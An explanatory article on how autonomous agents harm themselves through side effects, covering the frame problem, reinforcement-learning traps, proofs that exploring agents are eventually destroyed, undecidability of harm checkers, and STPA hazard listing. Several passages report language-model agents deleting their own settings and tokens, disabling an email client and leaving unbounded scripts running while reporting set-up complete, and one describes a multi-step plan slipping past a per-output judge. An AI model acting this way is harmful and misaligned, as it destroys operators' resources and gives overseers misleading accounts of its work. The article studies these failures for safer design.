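# Side effects of an agent's actions, and how to keep an agent from harming itself by accident

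## How an agent can be destroyed by its own action

In computer science, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its environment is everything those actions can affect. Most actions have effects besides the one the agent chose them for. These side effects usually fall on somebody else, as when a cleaning robot knocks over a vase, but sometimes they fall on the agent. Suppose an operator tells a maintenance agent to free disk space on the server it runs on. The agent deletes the largest directory it can find, which contains its own code and passwords, and stops working halfway through the job. Research on such accidents draws on logic, the theory of trial-and-error learning and, more recently, records of what language-model agents have done to the machines around them.

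The best-known illustration comes from *Cognitive Wheels*, an essay from the 1980s by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It describes a robot called R1 whose only task is to fend for itself. R1's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 finds the room and the key, and pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is also on the wagon. R1 has this fact in its memory but doesn't infer that moving the wagon will move the bomb. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before carrying it out. It has proved that pulling the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is working on a proof about how the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. Their last model, R2D1, sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, adding to its list of implications to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

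R1 misses an effect, and R1D1 tries to check every effect. R2D1 is built on the sound idea that most effects do not matter, but it has to examine each one to find out whether it matters, so sorting the effects takes as much work as checking them did. Better knowledge would not have been enough to save the robots. Dennett supposes that R1D1 has the correct probability of every effect it could detect, including a probability of 0.997 that the bomb stays on the wagon when the wagon moves. The robot still has to pick out that number in time from all the others, such as the probability of finding a live elephant in the room. Modern planners that check for side effects have the same difficulty. The maintenance agent also faces a deadline, because its disk keeps filling while it deliberates.

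### Saying what an action does

Dennett called this difficulty the frame problem. He took the name from logic, where McCarthy and Hayes had coined it in 1969 for the narrower problem of writing down what an action changes without also writing down everything it leaves unchanged. Logicians distinguish this from the ramification problem, which concerns an action's indirect effects, which follow from general laws about the world and which nobody would think to list under the action itself. The qualification problem concerns the endless conditions an action needs to succeed.

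*Reasoning about Action and Change*, a survey by Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), gives a small example that shows all of them. A room has two switches, *a* and *b*, and its light is on exactly when both are up or both are down. Switch *a* is up, *b* is down and the light is off when somebody toggles *a*.

Describe the toggle by a rule: if *a* was up it is now down, and if it was down it is now up. Classical logic cannot conclude from this rule that *b* is still down, since nothing in the rule forbids the toggle to move *b* as well. The designer can add a sentence to say that it does not (a "frame axiom"), but will then need such a sentence for nearly every pairing of an action with a property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* puts the total for M actions and N properties at almost M times N, so an agent with 100 actions and 1,000 properties to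 track would carry close to 100,000 sentences about nothing happening. Ray Reiter found a more economical way in 1991. He wrote one formula per property, naming every action that can change it:

*a* is up after action *x* if and only if (*a* was down and *x* toggles *a*) or (*a* was up and *x* does not toggle *a*).

The matching formula for *b* mentions only the toggling of *b*, so toggling *a* leaves *b* down. The number of formulas now grows only with the number of properties.

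Working out whether the light is on requires both the positions of the switches and a general law that the light is on when both are down. STRIPS, a planning language from 1971, describes each action by its preconditions and direct effects and provides no way to state such laws. A designer who adds the light to a STRIPS description must therefore revise the actions to state how each one affects it. Otherwise, the planner will still record the light as off when both switches are down. Dennett attributes R1's destruction to the assumption behind this design, that nothing changes except what the description of the action mentions.

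The light will come on only if the bulb works and current reaches the house. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues give the example of a war that has cut the power line, and there are many other possible exceptions. They do not think a better action language could fix this, because the problem comes from the gap between a physical situation and any description of it. For the maintenance agent, "deleting this log frees two gigabytes" is true unless another program has the file open, the file is a link, or a backup job restores it at midnight.

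McCarthy (1985), in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, objected to Dennett's wider use of "frame problem". He wanted to keep the term for the narrow question, which he thought non-monotonic logic (logic in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion) had essentially solved. For the general problem of expressing the consequences of actions and events, he liked Drew McDermott's name, the prediction problem. Separating the two seems right, and it prevents confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also counts the technical problem as more or less solved, but that solution doesn't help R1D1. Reiter's formulas let a designer state briefly what an action changes, but they don't identify which consequences are worth working out before the bomb goes off.

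Language models do not reason from lists of axioms, but the evidence on whether they avoid these problems is mixed. *ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on problems about actions in toy worlds, and many of the errors fit under the three classical headings. The models sometimes changed the state of objects that an action had not touched, and sometimes invented preconditions. In one case, a block is moved from the top of another block to the table, and the model records the moved block as clear but misses that the block underneath is now clear too. These models date from 2024, and their error rates are a poor guide to current systems.

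A newer test uses a single everyday question: the car needs a wash and the car wash is 100 metres away, so should one walk or drive? In *The Model Says Walk* (2026), six of seven models preferred walking on every phrasing of the question, and those six got only 9 of 108 prompts right across three scenarios of this type. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) calls the question a modern example of the frame problem. By the definitions above, it fits better under qualification, since the models overlook that the car has to be there, which is a condition for the action to succeed. In the same study, a prompt that made one model reason in structured steps raised its score from 0% to 85%. The model apparently had the missing fact all along, which puts it in much the same position as R1.

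### Rewards, traps and ergodicity

People often overlook consequences and mostly survive. McDermott replied to the philosophers that if people can jump to conclusions and get away with it, a machine may be able to as well. Jerry Fodor rightly objected that this doesn't tell anyone where the machine should stop thinking, though a builder may care less about that than a philosopher does. Dennett suspects that people seldom paint themselves into corners because they remember stories about fools who did, and because they check their progress often. But checking progress only helps if something can still be done about the mistakes it reveals. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, has exact terms for when something can still be done.

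The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020) sets out in the usual form. It has a set of states and a set of actions. Each pair of state and action has a reward, which is a number the agent receives, and a probability for each possible next state. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. The agent tries to maximise its expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on.

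Discounting can lead an agent to destroy itself knowingly. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, for a discounted total of 100. If it is destroyed and receives nothing from step 500 onward, the discounted loss is 0.99⁵⁰⁰ × 100, or about 0.66. The agent therefore gains by taking an action that gives it one extra unit of reward now and destroys it 500 steps later, even if it foresees its destruction.

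A trap is a state from which the agent can never get back to the states it could reach before. *TW-CRL* (2025) formally defines a trap relative to a goal, as a set of non-goal states that no action can take the agent out of. Its example is a robot that has pushed an object off a table and can no longer complete its task of moving it. This robot is undamaged and could still do a different task, whereas a destroyed robot is trapped with respect to every task. *TW-CRL* adds that environments typically do not label trap states or give a negative reward for entering them, so the agent gets no signal that it has made a mistake.

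An ergodic environment has no traps. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) names the destruction of a robot as a case where the property fails, since the robot has entered a state it cannot leave. Much of the theory assumes ergodicity all the same, partly because the usual standards of success misbehave without it. One such standard is asymptotic optimality, which asks that the agent's behaviour become as good as possible in the long run, given what has happened to it so far. An agent that jumps into a trap can pass this test, as *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, because once inside it does as well as anything could do inside. (There is also a proof, under stated conditions, that sufficiently thorough explorers are eventually destroyed.)

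Another standard is regret, the gap between the reward an agent collects and what the best policy would have collected. Jan Leike and colleagues, in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), note that in environments with traps, worst-case regret grows in proportion to time, because the agent can fall into a trap early and keep losing reward from then on. They replace ergodicity with an assumption they call recoverability: if the agent follows the worst possible policy for a while and then switches to the best one, the loss from the bad start must shrink as time goes on. This requires only that the best policy can recover, while ergodicity requires a way back under every policy.

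Neither assumption holds on the server. The maintenance agent can recover from deleting a cache, because other programs will fill it again. But if the agent deletes the only copy of an encryption key, no policy can recover the key.

### The agent as part of its environment

The standard model also wrongly places the agent outside its environment, sending actions in and getting observations and rewards back. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant illustrate this in *Embedded Agency* (2019) with a man called Alexei who plays a video game. He can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing he does in it can hurt him. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, is similar in that it considers every computable environment but is outside all of them. Demski and Garrabrant's other character, Emmy, acts in the real world. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store an accurate,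 detailed model of it. She is also made of the same stuff as everything else in it, so her actions can alter her too.

The maintenance agent is in Emmy's position. Its code, its memory files and the program that restarts it each morning are all in the directory it searches for things to delete, and the delete command works on them as on anything else. In AIXI's formalism, every action is followed by an observation, a reward and another action, so the formalism can't express an action that leaves nothing to compute the next one. A designer can imitate such an action with a trap state, where the reward is zero forever, but must then know which actions lead there.

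Builders should distinguish harm to the agent from harm to others, although one command can cause both. The evidence on file damage is mostly about harm to others. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 207 incidents and exploits, of which 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on: system files in 15% of reports, users' files in 14% and secrets such as passwords in 13%. But one agent, while installing a connection to an outside tool, corrupted the settings file and then deleted it, along with every server configuration and access token. Those were presumably the agent's own links to its tools. Because the collection consists of reports, it cannot show how often such incidents happen per hour of use.

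*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case of self-damage. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break language-model agents that had their own machines, email accounts and memory. One agent was under pressure to keep a message confidential but had no tool set up for deleting an email, so it disabled its email client altogether, and did not properly verify that the secret was gone. It lost one of its own means of acting, possibly for no benefit. The damage was reversible, because a person could set the client up again, but someone had to notice the problem first. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the reports that record its reaction.

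### Why self-modifying and creative agents are harder

A designer who cannot solve the prediction problem in general can still solve it in advance for the situations the agent is likely to meet. Dennett discusses programs built this way, around stereotyped scenes. They do well as long as events follow the expected pattern, but otherwise they fail, as insects do when their instincts mislead them, and an outside designer has to add a provision for the case. He thought they would stay insect-like until they could learn from their errors without the designer.

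Current agents have some of that freedom, which makes this kind of preparation much less useful. Shapira and colleagues let their agents edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. The software fed these instructions back to the model on every turn, so one bad edit can affect every later decision. It also produces an agent that nobody has examined, since the designer checked the agent only under the old instructions.

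Creative agents cause similar trouble without changing their own instructions. Dennett quotes McCarthy's story about a man who is given the puzzle of getting missionaries and cannibals across a river in a small boat. The man proposes using a bridge half a mile upstream and, when told there is no bridge, proposes a helicopter. Each exclusion rules out one idea, and he has another. An agent that can install packages and write its own scripts can also keep finding new options, and unlike the man, it can build the tools they require. People want such agents because some of their ideas will be good, but nobody has worked out the side effects of a tool that did not exist when the designer made the list.

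Reiter's formula shows how this can go wrong even in a careful design. Under the formula, switch *a* stays as it was after every action except toggling *a*. If the agent invents a new action that flips all the switches in the building, the formula implies that *a* will not move, because the new action is not on the list of exceptions. Similarly, the designers of the maintenance agent might list every command that can alter its password file. If the agent then writes its own clean-up script, their model will predict that the script leaves the file alone.

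## What no design can guarantee

The blanket rule that any action can have any effect at any time combines three claims of very different strength. The rule may seem prudent because a designer cannot list the effects of a script that the agent has yet to write.

The weakest claim is that any effect is logically possible. It isn't contradictory to suppose that deleting a log file switches off the building's lights. The same is true of nearly every pairing of an action with an effect, which is why logicians needed frame axioms. The claim is no use to a designer, because it applies equally to leaving the file alone.

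A stronger claim is that the agent cannot use its evidence to rule out an effect. Suppose the maintenance agent has deleted forty log files without trouble. That record is consistent with a harmless server, but also with one where a security program wipes the disk after the forty-first deletion. More deletions without trouble would not rule out such a program, because its threshold could always be higher.

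Only the claim that an effect is likely enough to act on gives the agent a reason to choose differently. Making that claim requires a probability and some idea of the loss. The agent can ignore a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a cache, but the same chance of losing the only copy of an encryption key may well be worth considering when the gain is two gigabytes of space.

Most of the mathematics below is about what an agent or its makers cannot rule out. It always takes a further assumption to say how likely those possibilities are.

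### An agent that tries everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies ideal learning agents that know almost nothing about their environment in advance. The environment can be anything whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The value of an agent's policy at a given moment is the discounted average of the rewards the agent can expect from then on. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the value does too.

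An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between its value and the best value still attainable shrinks to zero with probability 1. The weak version requires only that the average of this gap over time shrinks to zero. For example, if one lever pays out with probability 2/3 and another with probability 1/3, the strong version requires the agent's probability of pulling the better lever to approach 1. The weak version lets the agent keep pulling the worse lever forever, as long as the fraction of its pulls spent on that lever shrinks to zero.

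Even an agent in a trap can meet this standard, and Cohen and colleagues stress that it is much weaker than a requirement of low regret. One might therefore expect a cautious agent to meet it.

Their proof that it can't assumes that, in the true environment, no course of action brings the agent's value close to 1. They call this the No Heaven assumption. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but it never reaches a state where near-maximum rewards keep coming. Without the assumption, an agent that had found such a state could stop exploring and lose nothing. The assumption seems safe for any ordinary job.

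The core of the proof is the Try Everything lemma. Take any plan that a computer could follow, and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent will carry out that plan from that situation infinitely often. The argument is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the agent reformats its backup disk forty times and then never again.
2. Imagine another environment that matches the true one until the forty-first reformatting, and pays the maximum reward at every step after it. A computer could simulate this environment, so the agent's guarantee has to hold there too.
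3. The agent never reformats the disk a forty-first time, so the two environments look the same to it and its value is the same in both. By the No Heaven assumption, that value stays some distance below 1.
4. In the imagined environment, though, one more reformatting would raise the value to 1, and the opportunity keeps coming back. The gap never closes, and the guarantee fails.

The same argument works for any number in place of forty, so the agent can never stop. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument one step at a time to cover plans that take several steps. They also prove a similar lemma for weakly optimal agents, in which the situation has to recur with a positive frequency.

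Asymptotic optimality is a guarantee about every environment, however improbable, so it covers the imagined one even though that environment is absurd and the agent may consider it absurd too. The lemma therefore concerns effects that the evidence cannot exclude, and an agent with this guarantee has to test all of them. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question and might be missing a great deal.

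Call an event accessible if following some plan of fixed length, from a recognisable situation that keeps recurring, brings the event about with at least some fixed probability *e*. By the lemma, the agent follows the plan infinitely often. The probability that the event fails to happen is at most 1 − *e* for each run and at most (1 − *e*)ⁿ over *n* separate runs, which goes to zero as *n* grows. So with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, which proves the theorem. These events include the loss of the encryption key and the destruction of the agent.

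Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if its own destruction has become inaccessible. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but they think an agent in the real world would have to lose most of its ordinary abilities before its destruction became inaccessible. They note that even a pen gives a patient in a mental hospital the capacity for self-destruction. The word is a little harsh for engineering purposes, because a step towards incapacitation in this sense can be desirable, as when an operator puts the maintenance agent's code on a read-only disk.

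The term "destroyed" is deliberately left undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. If an agent starts a copy of itself on another machine before its own rewards stop, it may or may not count as destroyed, and the theorem holds either way.

No maker of language-model agents guarantees asymptotic optimality, so the theorem does not imply that those agents will be destroyed. Nor does it establish when any agent would be. In practice, it shows that "will eventually find the best policy, whatever the world is like" is a bad specification for anything that can break. Cohen and colleagues replace it with a more modest guarantee, for an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor (a person or trusted system that chooses actions in its place).

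### How small risks compound

The last step of the proof applies to much humbler agents. Any agent that faces a probability *e* of destruction at each trial survives *n* trials with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ:

| Risk per trial | Survives 100 trials | Survives 1,000 trials | Survives 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 36.6% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
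| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

If each new command has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fatal to the agent, its chance of survival drops below one half at the 693rd command. An agent that tries a hundred new commands a day reaches that point within a week.

The formula assumes that the risk is renewed at every trial, which is often false. Suppose that one clean-up script in every thousand destroys the server, and that the rest are harmless however often they run. Running a single script a thousand times is then no more dangerous than running it once, because surviving the first run shows that the script is one of the harmless ones. Running a thousand different scripts leaves only a 37% chance of survival. This is a large part of why creative agents are at greater risk than repetitive ones. (A busy server falls somewhere in between, since the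 same command can meet different files tomorrow.)

An agent has a chance of surviving forever if its risk of destruction falls fast enough with experience. If the risk is 1/2 at the first trial, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability of surviving *n* trials is 1/(*n* + 1), which goes to zero as *n* grows. If the risks are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the agent has a probability of one half of surviving forever. In that case destruction never becomes impossible, but it does become inaccessible, as Cohen and colleagues define the word, unless some other plan keeps a fixed chance of causing it.

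### When an agent should stop exploring

An agent can avoid testing every possibility by weighing each one by its probability, as AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner, does. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, and at some point it may stop exploring for good. Cohen and colleagues consider that reasonable and work through a small example.

The agent has a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0.5, and a doubtful action. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the doubtful action giving a reward of 0 forever. Otherwise, the doubtful action gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from that step on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/4 to this being step 0, 1/12 to step 1, 1/24 to step 2, and ever smaller probabilities to later steps. The discount factor is 0.9.

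If the agent never tries the doubtful action, its value is 0.5. Suppose it tries once at the start, keeps to the doubtful action if that pays, and otherwise goes back to the safe one. With probability 1/4 it gets 1 forever. With probability 3/4 it loses one step's reward and gets 0.5 from the next step on, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The trial is therefore worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875,

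which is better than 0.5, so the agent ought to explore.

Now suppose it tries the doubtful action at step 100 and gets nothing. Every starting date up to step 100 is out, and the probability that the action never pays has risen to 102/103. A later trial is worth at most

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455,

even on the generous assumption that the action will be paying by then if it ever pays at all. Since 0.455 is less than 0.5, the agent should stick with the safe action for the rest of its existence. It may be making a mistake. If the doubtful action begins to pay at step 500, the agent will go on earning half of what it could, and asymptotic optimality forbids exactly this kind of failure.

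Nothing in the example is dangerous so far. Suppose the trial at the start could also destroy the agent, with probability *d*, after which it earns nothing. The trial is then worth (1 − *d*) × 0.5875, which exceeds 0.5 for any *d* below about 0.15. An agent that reasons perfectly would therefore accept a one-in-seven chance of its own destruction to find out whether the other action gives more reward. By its own measure, it would lose only a future worth 0.5. The operator would also lose a server, which the reward leaves out. Weighing possibilities by probability prevents endless exploration, but it makes an agent careful only if the reward correctly reflects how bad its destruction would be.

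### Beliefs that the evidence never tests

An agent of this kind also depends on its prior, the probabilities it assigns to different environments before it has seen anything. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly AIXI can do with the wrong prior. The paper considers only universal priors, which give some probability to every environment in a very broad computable class, so one would expect an agent using them to be open-minded.

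Their "dogmatic prior" can be built around any policy that a computer could follow, however poor. It combines an ordinary universal prior with one added environment, which behaves just as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent keeps to the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever from the first deviation. For a small number ε, the added environment gets 1/(1 + ε) of the agent's belief and the ordinary prior gets the remaining ε/(1 + ε).

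With ε = 0.05, the agent is about 95.2% sure that any deviation means ruin. A deviation is therefore worth at most 0.048, even if its expected reward under the ordinary prior is the maximum. Following the policy is worth what the policy normally earns, because its expected reward is the same under both parts of the belief. So the agent will follow the policy whenever it expects the policy to earn more than 0.05, even though an alternative might earn 1.

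Experience doesn't correct this belief, because the punishing environment and the ordinary prior make identical predictions as long as the agent never deviates. After a million steps, the agent is still 95.2% sure that it is in the punishing environment. It could test the belief only by deviating, which it avoids because it expects deviating to be ruinous. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a more general construction, in which every environment is paired with a heavily weighted copy that punishes deviations.

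The agent will abandon the policy only when it expects to gain almost nothing by keeping it, because it then has little to lose. A maintenance agent convinced that every deletion is fatal would not test that belief until the full disk had nearly stopped the server, which is a bad time to test it.

Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for agents that care only about a finite number of steps. It averages over every way of scrambling the agent's actions, so the agent expects the same results whatever it does. An agent would have roughly this prior if it took "any action can have any effect" to mean that every action is equally likely to cause any given effect. Listing a directory and wiping it would look equally risky, and the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

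Both priors are artificial, and Leike and Hutter concede that the indifference prior rests on an unnatural choice of programming language. Their theorems show that giving every possibility some weight is not enough to make an agent sensible, though they do not show that any working system has priors like these. Leike and Hutter mention adding an exploration component as a remedy. If that component explores enough to guarantee asymptotic optimality, the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to the agent again.

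### Why no program can check every program for harm

Builders can read the code, which gives them an advantage over the agent. A script that uses no randomness always produces the same output from the same input, so one might hope for a checker that reads any script before it runs and reports whether it would do harm.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether running it would cause harm. The proof uses the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program ever finishes on a given input. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no single procedure can do this for every program. If a perfect harm checker existed, we could take any program T with an input and write a script that runs T in isolation and then does something harmful, such as erasing an encryption key. The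 script would cause harm exactly when T finishes, so checking the script would reveal whether T finishes. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives a more direct example. A program contains a copy of the checker and runs that copy on the program's own code. The program misbehaves if the verdict is "safe" and behaves if the verdict is "unsafe", so the checker is wrong either way.

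Both arguments are instances of Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice proved in 1953. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has that property.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence, meaning an AI that outdoes the best human minds in practically every field, and they assume that it could run any program. A far less capable agent can also meet this assumption. The maintenance agent meets it if it is allowed to write and run scripts in an ordinary programming language.

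Keeping the scripts short wouldn't be enough, because even a short program can run for a very long time. In an earlier version of the paper, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) give examples using Turing machines, a simple formal model of a computer. One with only five working states runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops, and one with six runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴.

The theorem limits what anyone can rule out, but it implies nothing about how often scripts do harm. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that any practical checker must accept an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive", but a builder can choose which kind of error to accept. A checker that rejects every script it fails to understand may never pass a harmful one, so its only mistakes would be rejecting harmless scripts. In a preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment,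 Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) describes this as a three-way choice, because no verifier for a fully general system can be free of error, complete and practical to run at once. Completeness is usually the least harmful of the three to give up.

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues that Alfonseca and colleagues were wrong to infer from Rice's theorem that containment is undecidable. The theorem covers only the relation between a program's inputs and outputs, not its running time or memory use, whereas Fox would call a program uncontained if it wrote a secret into memory and then erased it, even if the secret never appeared in the output.

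Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but less follows from this than it may appear. The direct proof from the halting problem does not use Rice's theorem, and it holds as long as running T is itself harmless. Fox also proves that a property outside the scope of Rice's theorem can be undecidable. His distinction is still useful for side effects that affect the agent itself. A script may return a correct list of files to delete but fill the disk with temporary data while computing it. No check of its output would catch this, but the operating system can stop any script that exceeds a set limit on time or space.

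### Programs that a builder can verify

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied to press coverage of the paper by pointing out that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers care about particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers have formally verified operating systems, and they can write new code so that it is easy to verify.

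Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated some of this. They accept that verification works for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think it useless for a machine that takes the state of the world as its input and can run any program. CSER answers that nobody has to build the machine that way. CSER is clearly right on the logic, but an agent with a command line can run any program, and people give agents command lines because they are so useful. CSER also grants that a program's consequences may be very hard to predict in practice, even when no theorem rules out predicting them.

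Melo and colleagues describe a possible restricted design. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation. If its input is L bits long, a builder could in principle test all 2ᴸ inputs and know for certain whether any of them produces a forbidden output. They offer 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable bound, but 80 bits is only about ten characters of text, and one machine running a billion tests per second would need some 38 million years to test every input.

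One safeguard is a filter, in which a judging function checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a default output known to be acceptable. For a maintenance agent, the judge might pass deletions inside one cache directory and replace everything else with "do nothing". No deletion outside that directory would then get through, whatever the model outputs. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, though, and somebody has to write a judge that can identify which files matter.

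The guarantee weakens again when the model runs in a loop, as it does in every agent. The loop may never end, even though each run of the model does, and the judge has examined only single outputs. The agent might move the encryption key into the cache directory and, ten steps later, empty the cache. A judge that looks only for harmful deletions would pass both steps. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that stops the whole system after a fixed number of steps. This makes questions about the complete run decidable again, though answering them is seldom practical.

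Gumbau Mezquita answers them directly. He proves that no general procedure can determine from a self-modifying system's present safety whether it will still be safe after its next change. He accepts that the safety of a fixed, finite system is decidable, although the computation is hopelessly long in the worst case, but an agent that modifies itself does not stay fixed. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing in any way that matters can have lasting certification.

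The proof seems to apply Rice's theorem correctly, but the conclusion goes further than the proof does. CSER's reply works here too, since the lack of a procedure that covers all systems and all changes doesn't stop a builder from proving something about one system and a narrow class of changes. If the maintenance agent may change only the age at which it deletes logs, and only to a whole number of days from 7 to 90, the builder can check all 84 versions in an afternoon. Gumbau Mezquita himself lists limits on what a system may change as one of the available compromises.

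### Whether unlikely effects matter

One practical objection is that most of these conceivable effects are too unlikely to bother with. Alfonseca and colleagues point out in their 2016 version that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't start a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people open apps all day. The philosopher Derek Leben, whom Fox quotes, warns that every action could possibly lead to harm, so a machine without a threshold for likely harm would never act, much as happened with R1D1.

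The objection is correct about logical possibilities, and mostly correct about effects that an agent cannot rule out. An agent needs a risk threshold, but the threshold has to account for the number of actions. If an operator will accept a 1% chance of losing the server over 10,000 new actions, and every action is equally risky, each may carry a risk of about one in a million, which is so low that ordinary testing can seldom confirm it. In practice the risk is very uneven. Listing a directory adds almost no risk, while ten actions at 1 in 1,000 use up the whole 1%. The operator can therefore allow most actions without deliberation and examine a few closely.

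The comparison with phones also relies on a track record. People trust apps because other people have run much the same code many times. A script the agent wrote a minute ago has no such record, and Alfonseca and colleagues themselves doubt that this trust extends to machines that keep adapting.

The effects that have damaged agents were usually easy to predict. An agent that deletes its settings file loses its settings, and one that disables its email client can no longer send email. Anyone who had considered either effect beforehand would have put its probability close to 1.

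## Listing what the agent can damage, itself included

A builder can catch effects as predictable as these by writing down what the agent could damage before it runs. For damage to the agent itself, the list starts with whatever the agent needs to keep working as designed:

- its process, the running program that passes information to the model and carries out the model's commands
- its host, meaning the machine and the operating system
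- its memory, including any notes it keeps for later sessions
- disk space for its notes and temporary files
- credentials, such as passwords and access tokens
- the network, which a language-model agent usually needs to reach its model at all
- its budget of money or model calls
- logs of what it has done
- backups
- the channel through which its overseers receive messages and can correct or stop it

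Logs and backups belong on the list because people need them when something else has gone wrong. They are easy to leave out, since the maintenance agent can keep deleting files without them. People tend to discover that logs or backups are missing only when they need them.

For each item, the builder should note where it is, what else depends on it and who could restore it. Several items are often in the same place. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested kept their memory, tool settings and operating instructions in a handful of text files, so a few deletions could remove all three.

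### Tracing and rating the effects

The builder then goes through the agent's actions and asks what each one does directly, what it does later, and what it does through other programs or people. Suppose the maintenance agent deletes a folder of old reports. The direct effect is ten gigabytes of free space. That night a backup program that mirrors the disk removes the reports from the backup too. The next day a colleague notices the free space and moves a large database onto the server, leaving it fuller than before.

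Delayed effects are easy to miss because the action looks finished. One researcher in the study by Shapira and colleagues asked an agent to write the time of its last check into a file and to watch whether the file went out of date. The agent started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the set-up was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, the agent correctly listed wasted resources among the problems, but it left both scripts running. In another test, a researcher disabled an agent's mail server by sending it about ten emails with attachments of roughly 10 MB each. The agent did not warn its owner that the storage was filling up.

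Each effect needs three ratings: how severe it is, whether anybody can reverse it, and how soon somebody would notice it. Reversibility often depends on how soon somebody notices. If the backups go back thirty days, a deletion spotted on the second day may take an hour to undo, while one spotted on the thirty-first day is permanent.

The builder has to consider likelihood when deciding which hazards to spend money on, but low likelihood is a poor reason to leave a hazard off the list. Leveson and Thomas (2018) point out in *STPA Handbook* that calculating likelihood means treating failures as random events, which does not suit software. Even for hardware, the figure can be badly wrong. In their example, the manufacturer of an aircraft battery expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

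Some engineers combine their ratings of a hazard into a single score. *STPA Guide*, a manual by Berger from the Finnish research institute VTT, introduces the Risk Priority Number, which in its usual form multiplies scores from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. A permanent loss can then rank below a nuisance. Losing the only copy of an encryption key might score 10 × 1 × 3 = 30, while a slow server every Monday scores 2 × 9 × 2 = 36. It seems safer to put irreversible hazards at the top, whatever their score.

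### Four ways for a command to be unsafe

A builder who relies on intuition will mostly question the commands that look dangerous. Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is a method from safety engineering that covers the others as well. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps:

1. Decide which losses are unacceptable and which hazards lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. "Nobody can read the customer data" is a hazard, whereas "the agent deletes the key" is a cause. They recommend at most seven to ten hazards.
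2. Draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to what and what information comes back.
3. For each command, find the circumstances in which it would be unsafe. A command can be unsafe because the controller does not give it, because the controller gives it, because it comes too early, too late or out of order, or because it stops too soon or lasts too long.
4. Work out why the controller might do this, and why a safe command might fail to take effect.

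Older methods mostly look for components that might break. Leveson and Thomas argue that this misses accidents in which every component works, and one of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which destroyed itself. Its software had to shut off the engines as soon as sensitive sensors in its legs detected touchdown. The sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected such signals, but the software requirements did not mention them, so the software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

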